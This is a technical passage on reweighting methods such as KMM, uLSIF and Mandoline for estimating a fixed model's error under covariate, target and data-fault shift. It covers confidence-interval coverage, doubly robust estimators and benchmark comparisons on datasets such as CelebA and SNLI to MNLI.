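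Those experiments concern training. When the model is fixed, we already know its losses on the source data, so we can look directly for the features that predict those losses and base the weights on those features. Slicing functions, described in a later section, also do this.

*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (Brenning and Suesse, 2026) reweights validation data for mapping, where monitoring stations cluster in some places but the model must predict everywhere. The user picks a few descriptors, such as an environmental variable and the distance to the nearest training station, and divides each into a few bins. Raking, an iterative procedure from survey statistics, then finds weights that give every bin the same share in the validation data as in the target. The method does not estimate a density ratio over all features.

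In the simulations, the noise variance rose fourfold from one side of the map to the other. Only weighting methods that used such descriptors, with validation cases at a wide range of distances, were nearly unbiased under random, clustered and preferential sampling. With one environmental variable and distance as descriptors, the effective sample size was 58% of the actual sample size under clustered sampling and 40% under preferential sampling. With three more variables, two of them irrelevant, and finer bins, it fell to 13% and 19%, and to 50% even under random sampling, where no weights were needed. The average bias did not grow, so the extra descriptors mainly reduced precision.

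Brenning and Suesse also mapped nitrogen dioxide across Germany from 503 stations, half of them in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Pollution varies much more in cities, so the unweighted estimates overstated the error for the mostly rural map. Weighting typically lowered them by 15% to 35%. The effective sample size was 63. The true error over the whole country is unknown, so we can see how large the correction was but can't confirm that it was right.

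Matching each descriptor separately can also miss a shift in how they combine. Suppose two yes/no features are independent and evenly split in the source. In the target, each is still evenly split, but the two are always equal. Raking leaves every weight at 1 because the separate shares already match. If the model errs on 20% of inputs where the features agree and on none where they differ, the estimated error is 10% but the target error is 20%. Using the four combinations as bins would give no weight to inputs where the features differ and would recover the 20%.

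### The same input with a different label

Covariate shift requires the model's error rate on each kind of input to be the same in the source data and in deployment. Suppose that, in deployment, the error rate on type A rises from 5% to 15% because customers with the same inputs now behave differently, while the rate on type B stays at 30%. If the target is half A and half B, its error is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 30% = 22.5%. KMM and uLSIF still estimate 17.5%, because they use only the inputs from the target, and those haven't changed. The kernel means still match and the effective sample size is still 64, so neither check reveals the problem. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

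When overlap was missing, the uncertainty was confined to type C, which has a 10% share. When the error rates within types change, the uncertainty has no such limit unless we assume how far those rates can move. If each type's rate can change by at most 5 points, the target error lies between 12.5% and 22.5%. Only labels from deployment can narrow this range further. With 400 labels, the directly measured error rate has a standard error of about 2 points, which is small enough to detect a rise from 17.5% to 22.5% most of the time.

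A different correction is possible under target shift, where the share of each label changes but the distribution of inputs given the label does not. *Learning under Target Shift* (Liu and Guo, 2026) gives the example of a disease that is more common at one hospital than another but causes the same symptoms at both. The correct weight is then the ratio of label shares, which depends on the label instead of the input.

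Suppose a test is positive for 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, and the model predicts illness whenever the test is positive. At the source hospital 10% of patients are sick, and at the target hospital 50% are. The model's error is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11% at the source and 15% at the target. Weighting the source patients by test result gives an estimate of 25%, which is further from the target error than the unweighted 11%. The weighted estimate is too high because it uses the source hospital's rate of healthy patients among those who test positive, which is 53%, when the rate at the target is 11%.

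The label weights can be found without target labels. At the target, 45% of tests are positive. Since the test is positive for 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, half the target patients must be sick. The weights are then 5 for sick and 0.56 for healthy patients, and the weighted error is 15%. Liu and Guo do the same for continuous labels, using kernel mean matching with weights that are a function of the label. They look for the function that makes the weighted source's kernel mean match the target's.

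The unlabelled data do not show which correction is right. A positive rate of 45% fits both assumptions, but they give error estimates of 25% and 15%. Some data, such as a positive rate above 80%, would rule out target shift, but the choice usually has to come from knowing whether the features cause the label or the label causes the features.

### Population changes and data faults

Faults in the software that prepares the inputs can also violate the covariate shift assumption. Suppose a fault records half of the type-B inputs as type A, and the model errs on 60% of them as a result. The target is still half A and half B, so its error is 0.5 × 5% + 0.25 × 30% + 0.25 × 60% = 25%. But the recorded mix is 75% A and 25% B, and reweighting to match that mix gives an estimate of 11.25%. Without the fault, both the error and the estimate would be 17.5%, so the fault lowers the estimate while raising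 the error.

Leest and colleagues studied this problem with a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. In one scenario, users really became less active. In another, the step that joins listening records to users failed and set the activity of half the users to zero. Low activity becomes more common in both scenarios, but zero activity means a high risk of leaving in the first and little risk in the second. They compared the estimated and actual F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the methods, optimal transport, pairs target inputs with labelled source examples and assumes that the features changed while the labels stayed the same.

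| What changed | Error assuming no change | Error with importance weighting | Error with optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Failed join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting estimated the error almost exactly after the change in users, but after the failed join it did worse than the unweighted estimate. The weights came from a classifier, but KMM and uLSIF would also assume that the relationship between features and labels stays the same.

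Their remedy uses records that data pipelines often keep, such as whether a join succeeded or how old a stored value is. From these records they estimate how often each fault occurs, then reproduce the faults at that rate in the labelled source data and run the model again. In the two-type example, they record half of the source's type-B examples as type A, which reveals the 60% error rate. They then weight the altered source to match the target, using only features that the faults did not affect.

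In one experiment, missing, outdated and inconsistent values were injected into 15 real datasets whose populations also differed. The combined method usually had the smallest error. With missing values in the subscriber data, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points assuming no change, 4.9 with weighting alone and 3.0 with the combined method. With outdated values, weighting alone was worse than assuming no change. Its F1 estimate was off by 17.0 points, compared with 11.4 assuming no change and 8.5 with the combined method. On a loan-default dataset with missing values, the combined method estimated F1 slightly worse than assuming no change.

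These experiments assumed that engineers had identified every fault. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, the combined method beat weighting alone on average in every dataset and metric once engineers knew of one fault, and it improved as they knew of more. The combined method cannot reproduce a change that left no trace in the records or the unaffected features. In a simulated twelve-week deployment, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled in week 8 and the model's performance dropped sharply, with or without the injected faults. The combined estimate missed the drop, and the labels that would have revealed it arrived 37 days later.

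## Confidence intervals for the reweighted error

Even when covariate shift holds and the source covers the target, the estimated error varies from sample to sample and depends on the fitted weights. A confidence interval gives a range that allows for this. A 95% interval should contain the target error in 95% of repeated samples, and the share of samples in which it actually does is its coverage.

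### The usual interval

The usual interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, because 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. For the self-normalised estimate it is

$$
\hat R_{\text{SN}}\ \pm\ 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \hat w_i^2\,(\ell_i-\hat R_{\text{SN}})^2}}{\sum_i \hat w_i}.
$$

In the two-type example, with 4 errors among 80 type-A examples and 6 among 20 type-B examples, the standard error is 5.5 points and the interval runs from 6.7% to 28.3%. The unweighted interval runs from 4.1% to 15.9%, which is narrower but does not contain the target error of 17.5%.

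The formula treats the weights as fixed, but KMM and uLSIF fit them to the target sample, so a different target sample would give different weights. The formula doesn't include $n_t$, so it can't account for this variation. In the two-type example, with 10,000 labelled examples and 100 target inputs, the formula gives a standard error of 0.55 points, but the actual standard error is 1.36 points.

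The formula also ignores bias. A weight cap of 2 gives weights of 0.625 for type A and 2 for type B, which makes the self-normalised estimate 1.4 points too low on average. More labelled examples then narrow the interval around the wrong value. The table gives the approximate coverage of a nominal 95% interval in both situations. In the last column the weights are fixed, so only the cap affects coverage.

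| Labelled examples | Weights fitted to 100 target inputs | Weights capped at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 86% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 21% |

Dependence between examples can also make the intervals too narrow. If 100 labelled records come from 20 customers with five identical records each, the sample has only 20 independent observations. The true standard error is then √5 ≈ 2.2 times the one computed by treating all 100 records as independent, and the coverage of a nominal 95% interval drops to about 62%.

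### The bootstrap

The bootstrap imitates repeated sampling by drawing new source and target samples from the existing ones, with replacement, and recomputing the weights and the estimate each time. The spread of these estimates is used as the standard error. Because the bootstrap also resamples the target inputs, it accounts for the noise that the usual formula leaves out.

The bootstrap needs a new set of weights for every redraw, which takes much more computation with KMM than with uLSIF. It does not remove the bias from capping the weights, since every redraw uses the same cap. Its standard theory assumes that the estimate changes smoothly with the data, but KMM's limits of 0 and $B$ on the weights can prevent this. For dependent data, the bootstrap should redraw whole customers, or blocks of consecutive records, instead of single examples.

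### Adding a prediction of the loss

The usual interval for a weighted estimate is valid in large samples only if the estimated weights approach the true ones at the rate $1/\sqrt n$ (Morrison, Gatsonis and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift*). Flexible estimators usually converge more slowly. For kernel-based least-squares fitting, Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi (2024, *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*) quote a rate between $n^{-1/4}$ and $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the smaller sample size. The bias from the weights can then shrink more slowly than the standard error, and when it does, coverage gets worse as the samples grow.

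The remedy in both papers is to add a prediction. For a fixed model, fit a function $\hat h(x)$ that predicts the loss from the input, using the source labels. The doubly robust estimate is

$$
\hat R_{\text{DR}}=\frac1{n_t}\sum_j \hat h(x'_j)+\frac1{n_s}\sum_i \hat w_i\big(\ell_i-\hat h(x_i)\big).
$$

The average over the target inputs is the predicted target error, and the weighted sum corrects it for the prediction's mistakes on the source. If we hold the fitted functions fixed, the bias is

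$$
\mathbb{E}_s\big[(\hat w-w)(r-\hat h)\big],
$$

so an error in the weights matters only where the prediction is wrong as well. In the two-type example, take the capped weights of 0.625 and 2, and suppose the predicted error rates are 7% for type A and 25% for type B instead of 5% and 30%. The plain weighted estimate is 14.5% on average and the prediction alone gives 16.0%. Together they give 17.0%, half a point below the target error.

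The estimate is consistent if either the weights or the prediction converges to the truth, and its normal interval is valid if the product of their errors shrinks fast enough. Two estimators that each converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$ are enough. The standard error now depends on both samples:

$$
\text{variance}\approx\frac{\operatorname{Var}_t\big(\hat h(x)\big)}{n_t}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}_s\big(\hat w(x)(\ell-\hat h(x))\big)}{n_s}.
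$$

With 10,000 labelled examples, 100 target inputs and accurate weights and predictions, this gives the correct 1.36 points.

In Yu and Szepesvári's bound for KMM, the distance between the kernel means multiplies the length of $r$. Now it multiplies the length of $r-\hat h$, which is small if the prediction $\hat h$ is good.

Morrison and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 observations and ten features, and estimated a classifier's Brier loss, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The unweighted estimate was 12% too low. The doubly robust estimate was unbiased if either the weight model or the loss model was correct, and biased if both were wrong. With flexible models for both, the bias was 1.1%. They then estimated the Brier loss of a lung-cancer model among Americans eligible for screening, using labels from a large trial and a target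 sample of 189 people from a national survey. The weighted estimate was 0.052 (standard error 0.0075), and the doubly robust estimate was 0.049 (standard error 0.0067). Both standard errors came from 1,000 bootstrap samples that followed the survey's clustered design. The survey did not record later diagnoses, so the true loss in this population is unknown.

The loss prediction should not be fitted on the same labels that are used to correct it. A function that memorises the source losses makes every $\ell_i-\hat h(x_i)$ zero, which removes the correction and makes the standard error far too small. Kato and colleagues therefore use cross-fitting. They split both samples in half, fit the uLSIF ratio and the loss prediction on one half, evaluate them on the other, then swap the halves. uLSIF suits this because it gives a weight for any input. KMM gives weights only for the source points it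 is fitted on, but it doesn't use labels, so it can be fitted on the evaluation half as long as the prediction is fitted on the other half.

Kato and colleagues use their formula to train regression models, so it needs a change for estimating a fixed model's error. They predict the label and use the squared difference between that prediction and the model's output as the predicted loss. This leaves out the random noise in the labels, which doesn't affect which model is best but is part of the error. Mistakes in the weights would therefore still be multiplied by the noise. Predicting the loss directly avoids this problem.

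Prediction-powered inference adds predictions in a similar way but does not rely on them fully. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, start from the weighted estimate. They then replace the labels with a model's predictions and compute a second quantity twice, once on the weighted source data and once on all the inputs, labelled and unlabelled. They add a multiple of the difference between these two results to the weighted estimate, choosing the multiple that minimises the variance. In large samples, the variance is then never higher than with weighting alone, even if the predictions are useless.

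In their simulations with covariate shift, coverage was close to nominal for a mean, a true positive rate, a false positive rate and the area under the ROC curve. Each of the 2,500 repetitions had 50,000 records, and each record had a known probability of being labelled, between 20% and 80%. The simulations therefore tested the variance formula with known weights. When the probabilities are estimated, their theorem requires something like a correctly specified logistic regression, which is a stronger condition than KMM or uLSIF generally meets.

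A model's own predictions cannot make the estimate of its squared error more precise. If they replace the labels, the predicted error is zero on every input, so the added term is zero too. A more precise estimate requires a separate predictor of the labels or a direct prediction of the loss.

### Kernel mean matching with dependent examples

The repairs so far mostly assume independent examples. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (October 2026) studies sequences in which neighbouring examples resemble each other, such as daily readings from a weather station.

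Its theorem bounds the error of the plain KMM estimate for losses between 0 and 1. It assumes covariate shift, a true ratio of at most $B$ and an expected loss that belongs to the RKHS. The distribution of inputs must stay the same along each sequence, and the dependence between inputs must fade exponentially with their separation. The bound is the sum of three parts:

- **Label noise** shrinks with the full number of labelled examples, because the theorem assumes that the noise is independent once the inputs are known.
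- **The draw of source inputs** shrinks with a smaller, effective number of examples, which falls as the dependence gets stronger.
- **The mismatch between kernel means** shrinks with both sample sizes, each divided by a logarithmic factor.

The constants are unknown in practice, so the researchers derive a usable approximation. Let $\rho(k)$ be the correlation between the expected losses of two examples $k$ steps apart. The dependence-adjusted sample size is

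$$
n_{\text{dep}}=\frac{n_s}{1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n_s-1}\big(1-\frac k{n_s}\big)\rho(k)} .
$$

Correlation between examples reduces the effective sample size, in addition to the reduction from uneven weights. If the losses are as strongly correlated as the inputs, and inputs $k$ examples apart have correlation $e^{-k^2/18}$, then 96 examples are equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

Losses are usually less correlated than inputs. The researchers model the expected loss as a random smooth function that changes over a typical distance $h$, which they estimate from the source losses. For $d$ features with standard deviation $\sigma_x$ and a correlation of $c_k$ between inputs $k$ steps apart,

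$$
\rho(k)=\frac{\big(1+a(1-c_k)\big)^{-d/2}-(1+a)^{-d/2}}{1-(1+a)^{-d/2}},\qquad a=\frac{2\sigma_x^2}{h^2}.
$$

With one feature and $h=1.5\,\sigma_x$, inputs with a correlation of 0.61 have expected losses with a correlation of 0.49. A smoother loss is easier for KMM to match, but it makes the losses of neighbouring examples more alike, so each example adds less information. The interval keeps its usual form, with standard error $\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}[\hat w_i(\ell_i-\hat R)]/n_{\text{dep}}}$, and still treats the weights as fixed.

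### Coverage in simulation

The simulation had 96 source and 96 target examples with one feature, normally distributed around 0 in the source and 0.85 in the target. It estimated the squared error of a fixed, imperfect predictor. The table gives the results for nominal 95% intervals over 300 repetitions.

| Interval | Coverage | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 8.0% | 0.0019 |
| KMM, examples treated as independent | 85.3% | 0.0055 |
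| KMM, block bootstrap | 96.7% | 0.0133 |
| KMM, adjusted for the correlation of the inputs | 98.7% | 0.0150 |
| KMM, adjusted for the correlation of the losses | 97.0% | 0.0120 |
| KMM, theoretical bound | 100% | 5.12 |
| True density ratio as weights | 62.7% | 0.0033 |
| Independent labelled target examples | 91.7% | 0.0024 |

The theoretical bound is useless for a loss between 0 and 1, because the term for the random draw of source inputs alone is 5.12.

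The adjusted interval's coverage is partly due to its width. The KMM estimate missed the target error by 0.0025 on average. If the errors were normally distributed, a 95% interval would have a half-width of about 2.5 times that average, but the adjusted interval's is 4.8 times. One likely reason is that the formula includes all the variation in the source inputs, even though the fitted weights partly correct for an unrepresentative sample. The adjusted interval's coverage also rose with sample size, from 85.0% with 32 examples to 94.3% with 48 and 99.7% with 256. Intervals that treat the examples as independent had coverage of 64.7% with 32 examples and 91.3% with 256.

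The test was favourable because the researchers estimated $h$ beforehand from 2,500 separate source observations, far more than the 96 in each run, and because the shift was mild, with a mean squared weight of about 2.1.

### Coverage on monitoring data

The real data were fine-particle pollution (PM2.5) in Beijing, ozone readings from the US Environmental Protection Agency, and daily maximum temperatures from the US weather agency NOAA. A random forest predicted each quantity, and the task was to estimate the forest's squared error at other stations or, for PM2.5, in a later period. Each of 250 trials used 128 or 256 consecutive observations from one source station. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals around the KMM estimate.

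| Data | Treated as independent | Block bootstrap | Adjusted for inputs | Adjusted for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PM2.5 | 90.0% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| Ozone | 74.4% | 77.2% | 97.6% | 88.4% |
| NOAA | 50.4% | 56.8% | 88.4% | 71.2% |

Both adjustments helped on all three datasets, and the cruder one, which uses the correlation of the inputs, had higher coverage each time. Its intervals were 6% wider for PM2.5, about 80% wider for ozone, and more than twice as wide for NOAA. It is the better choice for a user who cares more about coverage than width.

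These figures are probably optimistic. The researchers tried four sample sizes and three weight caps, then reported the combinations with the best coverage and interval scores. Selecting those combinations requires target labels, which a user of the method doesn't have.

The shortfall for NOAA is too large for dependence alone to explain. The forest used only the minimum temperature, precipitation and the time of year. A coastal and a desert station can have the same values for all three and still have different maximum temperatures, so the covariate shift assumption may well fail. If it does, widening the interval would not correct the resulting bias, because the interval's centre would stay the same.

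A separate comparison checked the point estimates on the same three sources, using 141 NOAA, 48 PM2.5 and 50 ozone tasks and a weight cap of 10. The table gives the average absolute error in estimating the forest's squared error, multiplied by 1,000.

| Data | No weights | Classifier weights | KMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOAA | 2.09 | 2.05 | 2.13 |
| PM2.5 | 2.14 | 2.05 | 2.44 |
| Ozone | 1.37 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

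Classifier weights were best on all three, and KMM beat the unweighted estimate only for ozone. KMM was the best of the three methods at estimating the average of the measured quantity, cutting the unweighted estimate's error by 18% to 25%. Matching the inputs evidently helped more with the readings than with the model's errors. The same group's study of spatial shifts, covered in the next section, tests KMM on error estimation more broadly.

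### The weight cap and the interval

In the simulation, raising the cap from 5 to 30 widened the adjusted interval from ±0.0065 to ±0.0096, while coverage stayed between 94.7% and 98.0%. A low cap did no harm there because only about 7% of the target lay where the true ratio exceeds 5.

In a test with less overlap, a low cap increased the bias. The researchers took real features of Californian housing districts, simulated a response, and tilted the source and target in opposite directions. They estimated the average response in the target from 256 examples of each, but did not compute intervals. At a moderate tilt, the largest true ratio was about 20, and the results stopped changing once the cap was near that value. At a stronger tilt, raising the cap from 5 to 20 cut the bias from 0.061 to 0.001, but the effective sample size, which accounts for uneven weights, fell from 52 to 15.

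At the strongest tilt, the largest true ratio was 4,740. Capping the ratios at 5 left a bias of 0.153 and an effective sample size of 52. Because the response lies between 0.08 and 0.92, the usual interval would have a half-width of at most roughly 0.11. That is less than the bias, so the interval would miss the true value in most samples. Raising the cap to 100 reduced the bias to 0.047 but also reduced the effective sample size to 4.

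With a cap of 10, KMM had a smaller average error than the true ratio at the stronger tilt (0.046 against 0.065) but a larger one at the strongest (0.126 against 0.101). The unweighted errors at these tilts were 0.163 and 0.240.

### Coverage tests for uLSIF

None of the uLSIF studies described so far measures how often an interval built from uLSIF weights contains a fixed model's target error, though such a test may exist elsewhere. The closest result is from Enabe and Provasi, who fit a neural network with the same least-squares objective and add constraints on its averages. They give a PAC-Bayes bound, an upper limit on the average error of models drawn at random from a chosen distribution.

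In simulation, a bound with a nominal coverage of 95% held in more than 99% of 200 runs with 10,000 examples, and its median was less than twice the true error. A version that stays valid as the sample grows held in all 100 runs, but with 100 examples it was 0.08 to 0.12 when the true error was about 0.02. Both tests used the true density ratio, so they provide little evidence about fitted weights. On real data, one coverage test failed, and coverage across the data splits varied with how far the labels had shifted.

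Users of either method can measure coverage on their own data by repeating the earlier test on two halves of the labelled source and counting how often the interval contains the error on the half that serves as the target. With 100 repetitions, the measured coverage would fall between roughly 91% and 99% if the true coverage were 95%. The error on the target half is also noisy, so that half should be much larger than the biased selection from the other half.

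## Tests of the two methods on estimating a model's error

Researchers can test KMM and uLSIF by comparing the fitted weights with a known density ratio, or by comparing the estimated error with the model's actual error on held-back target labels. The two tests can rank the same weights differently. In the earlier sample of 84 type-A and 16 type-B examples, KMM's weights differed from the true density ratio but gave a better estimate of the error than the true weights did.

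### Accuracy of the fitted ratio

Kanamori and colleagues ran an early comparison in the 2009 paper that introduced uLSIF. They drew the source inputs from a standard normal distribution in up to 20 dimensions. The target had the same distribution, except that the mean of the first coordinate was 1 instead of 0. The true ratio is then $\exp(x_1-\frac12)$, so only the first coordinate affects the weight. Each run had 1,000 target inputs and 100 source inputs. They scaled the fitted and the true weights to each sum to 1, took the mean squared difference between them, and averaged it over 100 runs.

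Besides KMM and uLSIF, the tests covered separate estimates of the source and target densities, weights from a kernel logistic regression, and the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP). KLIEP models the weight with the same sum of bumps as uLSIF, but chooses the coefficients that maximize the average log weight over the target inputs while keeping the average weight over the source inputs at 1.

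The error of the separate density estimates rose sharply with the dimension. uLSIF, KLIEP and logistic regression had much smaller errors. KMM tended to do poorly, which Kanamori and colleagues attribute to its kernel width. They used cross-validation to set the widths of the other methods but gave KMM the median distance between inputs. In ten dimensions that distance is about 4.5, so two inputs that differ only by 1 in the shifted coordinate still have a similarity of 0.975, and the shift barely changes the kernel's value. Comparing tuned methods with an untuned KMM fairly reflects how people use KMM, but it doesn't show how well KMM does with a good kernel.

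Kanamori and colleagues found that every method's error fell as the number of source inputs rose from 50 to 150, but some of that fall comes from the error measure, because the scaled weights shrink as the sample grows. Equal weights, which ignore the shift, would have an error of about 0.00017 with 100 source inputs, and their error with 150 would be one-ninth of their error with 50.

They also tested the weights in two applications. In the first, they trained models on 100 weighted examples from each of nine datasets with an artificial shift. The average test error, divided by the error of unweighted training, was 0.96 with uLSIF, 0.94 with KLIEP and 1.17 with KMM. In the second, they looked for outliers by treating a possibly contaminated dataset as the source and a clean one as the target, so that outliers should get weights near zero. They scored each method by the probability that it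 ranks a random outlier as more irregular than a random normal point, which is 0.5 for guessing. The average over 12 datasets was 0.661 for uLSIF, 0.685 for KLIEP, 0.608 for KMM and 0.530 for logistic regression. The median width does not explain KMM's lower score than uLSIF and KLIEP here, since they tried several other widths and found that the median worked reasonably well.

In the later paper on KuLSIF, the kernelised form of uLSIF, Kanamori and colleagues again measured the accuracy of the estimated ratio but left out KMM. The version of KMM that learns a weight function has the same solution as KuLSIF, so comparing their accuracy would have been pointless. With 500 inputs from each of two normal distributions in up to ten dimensions, KuLSIF, kernel logistic regression and a kernelised relative of KLIEP all gave stable results. Estimating the two densities separately failed once there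 were several dimensions. KuLSIF used the median width for its kernel.

They then used 13 real datasets, for which the true ratio is unknown. To approximate it, they trained a classifier on each dataset, redrew the labels from its predicted probabilities, and used the inputs with one label as the source and those with the other as the target. They could make the shift as small as they liked by moving the probabilities closer to 1/2 before redrawing the labels. With no shift, logistic regression tuned by cross-validation was the most accurate. As the shift grew, its accuracy varied a lot on datasets whose classes are easy to separate, while KuLSIF had moderate errors throughout. However, they measured these errors at source and target inputs combined, whereas an estimate of a model's error uses the weights only at source inputs.

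The inventors of uLSIF and their collaborators ran all of these tests. The results give good reason to prefer uLSIF to an untuned KMM when the aim is to estimate the density ratio itself.

### Slicing functions

Chen and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of the two methods for estimating a fixed model's error. They ran both as baselines for their own method, Mandoline, which uses slicing functions. A slicing function answers a simple yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether a photo is blurry or whether a sentence contains the word "not". The user writes a few of these to cover the ways deployment probably differs from the evaluation data, and Mandoline computes the weights from the answers alone.

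As with any weighting on fewer features, the slices need to cover only the properties that both shift and affect the model's errors. If they miss one, the estimate is biased.

The weights come from a form of KLIEP. Let $\phi(x)$ list the answers for input $x$, coded as 1 and −1, plus the products of any pairs of answers that the user thinks are related. The weight is

$$
\hat w(x)=\frac{\exp\big(\delta^\top\phi(x)\big)}{\frac1{n_s}\sum_i\exp\big(\delta^\top\phi(x_i)\big)},
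$$

with the coefficients $\delta$ that maximise

$$
\frac1{n_t}\sum_j\delta^\top\phi(x'_j)-\log\Big(\frac1{n_s}\sum_i\exp\big(\delta^\top\phi(x_i)\big)\Big).
$$

In the two-type example, one slicing function is enough. It equals 1 for type B and −1 for type A. The target is half type A and half type B, so the first term is zero, and the second is smallest when $0.8e^{-\delta}=0.2e^{\delta}$, which gives $\delta=0.693$. The exponentials are then 0.5 for type A and 2 for type B, and their source average is 0.8. Dividing by this average gives the true weights, 0.625 and 2.5.

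With a single slice this is the same as counting shares. With eight slices there are 256 possible combinations of answers, many of them rare, and counting needs a weight for each one that occurs. In one task, Chen and colleagues used eight slices and four related pairs, so they estimated only 12 coefficients. They fit the coefficients on one half of the source and estimate the error on the other half. A user who knows how often a slicing function is wrong can also supply that rate as a correction, but Chen and colleagues did not use this option in their tests on real data.

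### Results on network features

Chen and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy, which is one minus its 0/1 error, in three tasks:

- **CelebA**: a network classifies photos of faces as male or female. Blurry photos make up about 1% of the source and 30% of the target.
- **CivilComments**: a language model classifies online comments as toxic or not. The target has a different mix of comments that mention eight identity groups, such as women or gay people.
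- **SNLI to MNLI**: a language model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The source, SNLI, has sentences of one genre, and the target, MNLI, has many genres.

The tests applied KMM, uLSIF and a logistic-regression classifier to features from a neural network, and all the weights were self-normalised. The table gives the average absolute error of the estimated accuracy in percentage points.

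| Task | No weights | Classifier | KMM | uLSIF | Mandoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 1.96 | 0.47 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0.16 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 1.74 | 0.53 | 1.76 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| CivilComments | 1.62 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| SNLI to MNLI, three answers | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| SNLI to MNLI, two answers | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6 |

On CelebA, KMM and uLSIF did no better than using no weights, even though the shift is simple. The ResNet-50 models were right on 97.5% of sharp photos and 91% of blurry ones, so correcting for the shift only requires averaging these accuracies with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 95.6%. The features also contain the information needed for this correction, since the classifier weights removed most of the estimation error.

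A possible explanation is that both methods returned nearly equal weights because the kernel width was wrong. Chen and colleagues do not say this, but their results for the six individual models fit it. The unweighted errors were 2.07, 2.00, 1.69, 1.83, 1.82 and 1.73 points, and KMM's were 2.21, 2.04, 1.65, 1.84, 1.76 and 1.68. They ran KMM and uLSIF on random subsets of 10,000 source and 10,000 target images. An unweighted accuracy from 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.16 points, so KMM's results are what an unweighted average over the subset would give. With correct weights, the errors would have scattered around zero.

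For CivilComments, Chen and colleagues used one model and three target sets, which they created by keeping random fractions of each group of comments. We can use the error on each target to work out the accuracy that each method estimated.

| Target set | True accuracy | No weights | KMM, features | uLSIF, features | KMM, slices | uLSIF, slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93.4% | 92.5% | 93.3% | 92.8% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
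| Second | 89.5% | 92.5% | 93.1% | 89.4% | 89.6% | 90.2% |
| Third | 93.4% | 92.5% | 93.4% | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.4% |

On the network's features, KMM's estimate was within 0.11 points of the true accuracy on two targets and 3.6 points off on the other, where it did worse than using no weights. But KMM gave almost the same estimate for all three targets, so the two near-exact results may be luck. Those two targets happened to have a true accuracy close to that estimate. uLSIF clearly detected the drop in accuracy on the second target, but it corrected only about a third of the error on the other two.

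In the SNLI to MNLI task, the true accuracy of the eight models changed by 6.2 points on average, rising for five and falling for three. KMM changed the estimates by only 0.6 points on average and uLSIF by 0.4. KMM moved six of the eight estimates in the right direction and left the other two almost unchanged, while uLSIF moved five in the wrong direction. The accuracy of a BERT model trained on SNLI fell from 89.5% to 73.9%, but KMM estimated 88.5% and uLSIF 89.9%. When Chen and colleagues merged "contradicts" and "neither" into one answer, KMM, uLSIF and the classifier all gave worse estimates on average than using no weights.

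The kernel width is again a plausible cause. KMM's width was fixed at 1.0 for this task. If the features numbered a few hundred and each had a variance near 1, two typical inputs would be more than 20 widths apart, so their similarity would be practically zero. KMM then gives every example nearly the same weight, as described in the section on choosing the settings.

### Results on slices

Chen and colleagues also ran the other methods on the slices instead of the features. For SNLI to MNLI, the slices were nine yes/no questions about the model's predicted answer and the range its uncertainty fell in. The table gives the largest error over the eight models, in points.

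| Weights | Features, three answers | Slices, three answers | Features, two answers | Slices, two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6 | 15.6 | 9.3 | 9.3 |
| Classifier | 17.9 | 15.7 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
| KMM | 14.6 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| uLSIF | 16.0 | 18.9 | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Counting shares | – | 5.9 | – | 2.7 |
| Mandoline | – | 5.9 | – | 2.7 |

KMM matched Mandoline and simple counting when its inputs were slices. Its fixed kernel width suits slices much better than network features. If the answers are 0 and 1, two inputs with different predicted answers are at least 1.4 apart, so at a width of 1.0 their similarity is at most 0.37 and the kernel can separate them. uLSIF's largest error was larger than that of the unweighted estimate. One possible cause is that uLSIF sets negative coefficients to zero, which distorts the weights when bumps overlap, as they do on related slices. We can't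 check this from the published results.

For CivilComments, the slices recorded which identity groups a comment mentions. With these slices, KMM's average error fell from 1.25 to 0.07 points, below Mandoline's 0.12, and uLSIF's fell from 0.39 to 0.30. When the slices came from keywords such as "man" and "men" instead of human annotations, the average errors were 0.20 for KMM, 0.35 for uLSIF and 0.10 for Mandoline. Most of Mandoline's advantage on these tasks therefore comes from the slices, not from how it fits weights.

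On CelebA, with blurriness as the only slice, KMM's estimates of the three ResNet-50 models' accuracy were off by 0.94, 0.80 and 0.64 points, and uLSIF's by 0.93, 0.80 and 0.65. Counting shares was off by only 0.16, 0.19 and 0.12. Most of this gap probably arose because KMM and uLSIF used subsets of 10,000 source photos, each with only about 100 blurry ones, while counting used the whole source, with over a thousand. With about 100 blurry photos, the accuracy on them has a standard error of nearly 3 points. Because they carry 30% of the weight, this adds a standard error of about 0.9 points to the estimate. KMM and uLSIF agree so closely because both apparently found the right weights for the same subset.

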